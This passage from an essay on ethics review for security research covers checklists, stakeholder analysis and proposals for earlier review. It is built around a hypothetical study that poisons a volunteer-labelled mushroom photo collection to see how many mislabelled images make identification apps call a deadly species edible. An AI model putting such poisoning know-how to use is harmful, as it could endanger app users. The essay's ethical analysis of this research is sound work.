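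These interviews cannot show how common either reaction is. Researchers who care about ethics were probably more likely to take part, so box-ticking may be more common than the interviews suggest. A conference could get better evidence by asking independent readers to compare ethics sections from before and after a rule changed, without telling them which were which. The 2027 change gives USENIX a good opportunity to do this. USENIX could also compare how often attack papers and other papers lack an appendix.

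Several interviewees wanted a checklist like the one used by NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. In the 2025 version, authors answer standard questions with "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and add a short justification. One question covers safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. An example in the guidance is requiring people to accept conditions before they get access. Authors should also mention harmful uses that follow directly from their work, but they don't have to list every remote possibility.

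A checklist is easier to complete and compare than a page of prose, and it reduces the chance that a paper will be rejected over a missing heading, but it is also easier to fill in without thinking. The NeurIPS question about safeguards concerns what authors release, so reviewers would learn little from the answer about an experiment that had deceived volunteers. Conferences could use a short checklist to identify the risky attack papers and require a full analysis only for those.

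### A worked example: poisoned mushroom photographs

A stakeholder analysis can change a project. Suppose, for example, that a public collection contains 100,000 photographs of mushrooms, which volunteers upload and label. Developers use it to train phone apps that identify edible mushrooms. A university team wants to know how easily someone could poison the collection. It plans to upload 200 pictures of a deadly species labelled as an edible one, wait a month to see whether volunteers notice, and then remove the pictures.

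Under the 2026 guidelines, authors should identify the stakeholders, consider how the research and its publication could affect each of them, describe the safeguards, and explain the decision. The table shows these steps for the team's first plan.

| Stakeholder | Effect of the live experiment | Effect of publication | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use the apps | They could eat a deadly mushroom if a developer trains on the false labels. | An attacker could repeat the method. | Test only a private copy, and warn developers before publishing. |
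| Volunteers | The team deceives them and wastes their time. | They may become suspicious of honest newcomers. | Recruit volunteers who agree to check a private set of pictures. |
| Maintainers and app developers | They may have to find and remove false labels. | They may have to recheck old data and retrain models. | Tell them early and suggest a practical fix. |
| Research team | The student who uploads the pictures could face legal trouble. | People may blame the team for later attacks. | Avoid the live test, and agree in advance who will handle reports of misuse. |
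| Attackers | They gain nothing unless they notice the test. | They learn how many pictures they need. | Withhold the program that chooses the most effective pictures. |

The live experiment is clearly unacceptable. A developer could download the collection during the month, and removing the pictures later would not change that copy. The experiment is wrong judged by outcomes, because it could kill someone, and by rights, because the volunteers have not consented to it.

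The team can answer most of its question safely by adding the false labels to its own copy and training its own model. To study the volunteers, it can examine public records of past corrections. It can also ask 30 of them to check a private set of pictures after telling them that some labels may be deliberately wrong. They will probably be more careful than usual, so the result will be a rough upper estimate of how many false labels volunteers normally catch.

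Whether to publish depends partly on what the team finds. Suppose 150 false labels make its model call the deadly species edible in 40% of new photographs. The maintainers could then require two experts to confirm every picture labelled as an edible species that resembles a deadly one. This check would also catch honest mistakes, so the warning would be valuable even if no attacker ever appeared.

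Ninety days before publication, the team could notify the maintainers and every app developer it can identify. It could then publish the number of pictures, the experiment and the fix, but keep the selection program private. The appendix should also admit that some people will keep using old apps and that the team will not know everyone who has downloaded the collection.

If the maintainers could not check the labels, the case for publishing the exact number would be much weaker. The team could still warn people not to eat a mushroom just because an app calls it safe, without describing the attack method.

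The analysis does not settle how much weight each harm deserves, and the team has a stake in the answer because it wants to publish. An ethics committee should therefore ask for details it can check, such as when the team contacted the maintainers and what they replied. It should also ask when the team did the analysis, because a team that had already run the live experiment could fill in a similar table and present the removal of the pictures as a safeguard.

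### Review after the work is done

The main weakness of conference review is that researchers have usually finished their experiments by the time an ethics committee sees the paper. The committee can refuse to publish a study that deceived maintainers or endangered users, but it cannot protect them. The IRB in Minnesota had the same problem when it ruled on the Linux study after the study had ended.

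Conference review offers limited protection against harm from publishing. USENIX lets authors post a preprint, give talks and disclose flaws publicly while it is reviewing their paper, so an attack may be public before the committee has raised any questions. Authors can also take a rejected paper to another conference. Others reach the public without a security conference, as a company can by publishing on its own website and as the researcher who invented bixonimania did.

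Rejection can still deter other researchers, because their careers depend on publishing at leading conferences. One chair told Hantke and colleagues that people willing to act unethically would have no reason to stop if conferences never rejected papers for it. But deterrence works only if researchers know the rules before they start. Some interviewees wanted more feedback on ethical decisions, and Hantke and colleagues support publishing anonymised accounts of why committees rejected papers. Researchers would probably learn more from such accounts than from general principles, but the accounts would have to leave out details that reveal an unfixed flaw.

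### Proposals for earlier review

The simplest proposal is to let researchers ask an ethics committee for advice before an experiment. Two senior interviewees recalled such a service, but it closed because few people used it. Researchers who overlook ethical problems are also unlikely to ask for advice about them. Three junior researchers wanted to consult a committee early, while at least four senior ones thought committees did not have enough time.

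In a 2024 study of how researchers scan other people's servers, Hantke and colleagues suggested pre-registration, in which researchers record their plan before starting, as many medical researchers do. A committee could then check whether they had followed the plan or invented a justification later. Registration protects people only if someone reads the plan and can object to it. A public plan could also spoil a test that depends on surprise, so researchers would sometimes need to register it confidentially.

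Dirksen and colleagues proposed federated review boards in the same year, as a practical way to review studies early. Boards that work together could share security experts, whom many universities lack, and help researchers in countries with no review board. Reidsma and colleagues had earlier suggested a standard set of questions about disclosure that existing boards could adopt. The questions would be cheaper to introduce but would cover only one part of the problem.

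Hantke and colleagues want a body that serves all the main conferences, develops shared rules and advises on difficult projects at the design stage. They have started a public ethics wiki as a first step. Their interviewees gave an average score of 4.0 out of 5 to a single ethics committee for all four conferences, and 4.6 to adding outside ethics experts to committees. These scores are probably too favourable, because the interviewers had asked people to ignore whether the ideas were feasible. When discussing practicalities, several people doubted that conferences with different managements could share a committee, and reviewers already have too much work.

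Early review would be more manageable if it covered only projects that test live systems without consent, deceive people or release false material to the public. Most poisoning studies use closed tests and would not need it. Conferences could enforce the rule by accepting studies that do need early review only if an independent group had approved their plans in advance. Authors could submit the group's decision with the paper, which would save the ethics committee some work.

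Advance approval alone would not address the harm that publishing can cause, because nobody knows at the start what an experiment will find. Before the 250-document study was run, nobody could have told a board how few documents the attack would need. A closed test can therefore be safe to approve and still produce a result that needs careful handling. Researchers who discover an attack that works on products in use should have to return to the reviewers before posting a preprint.
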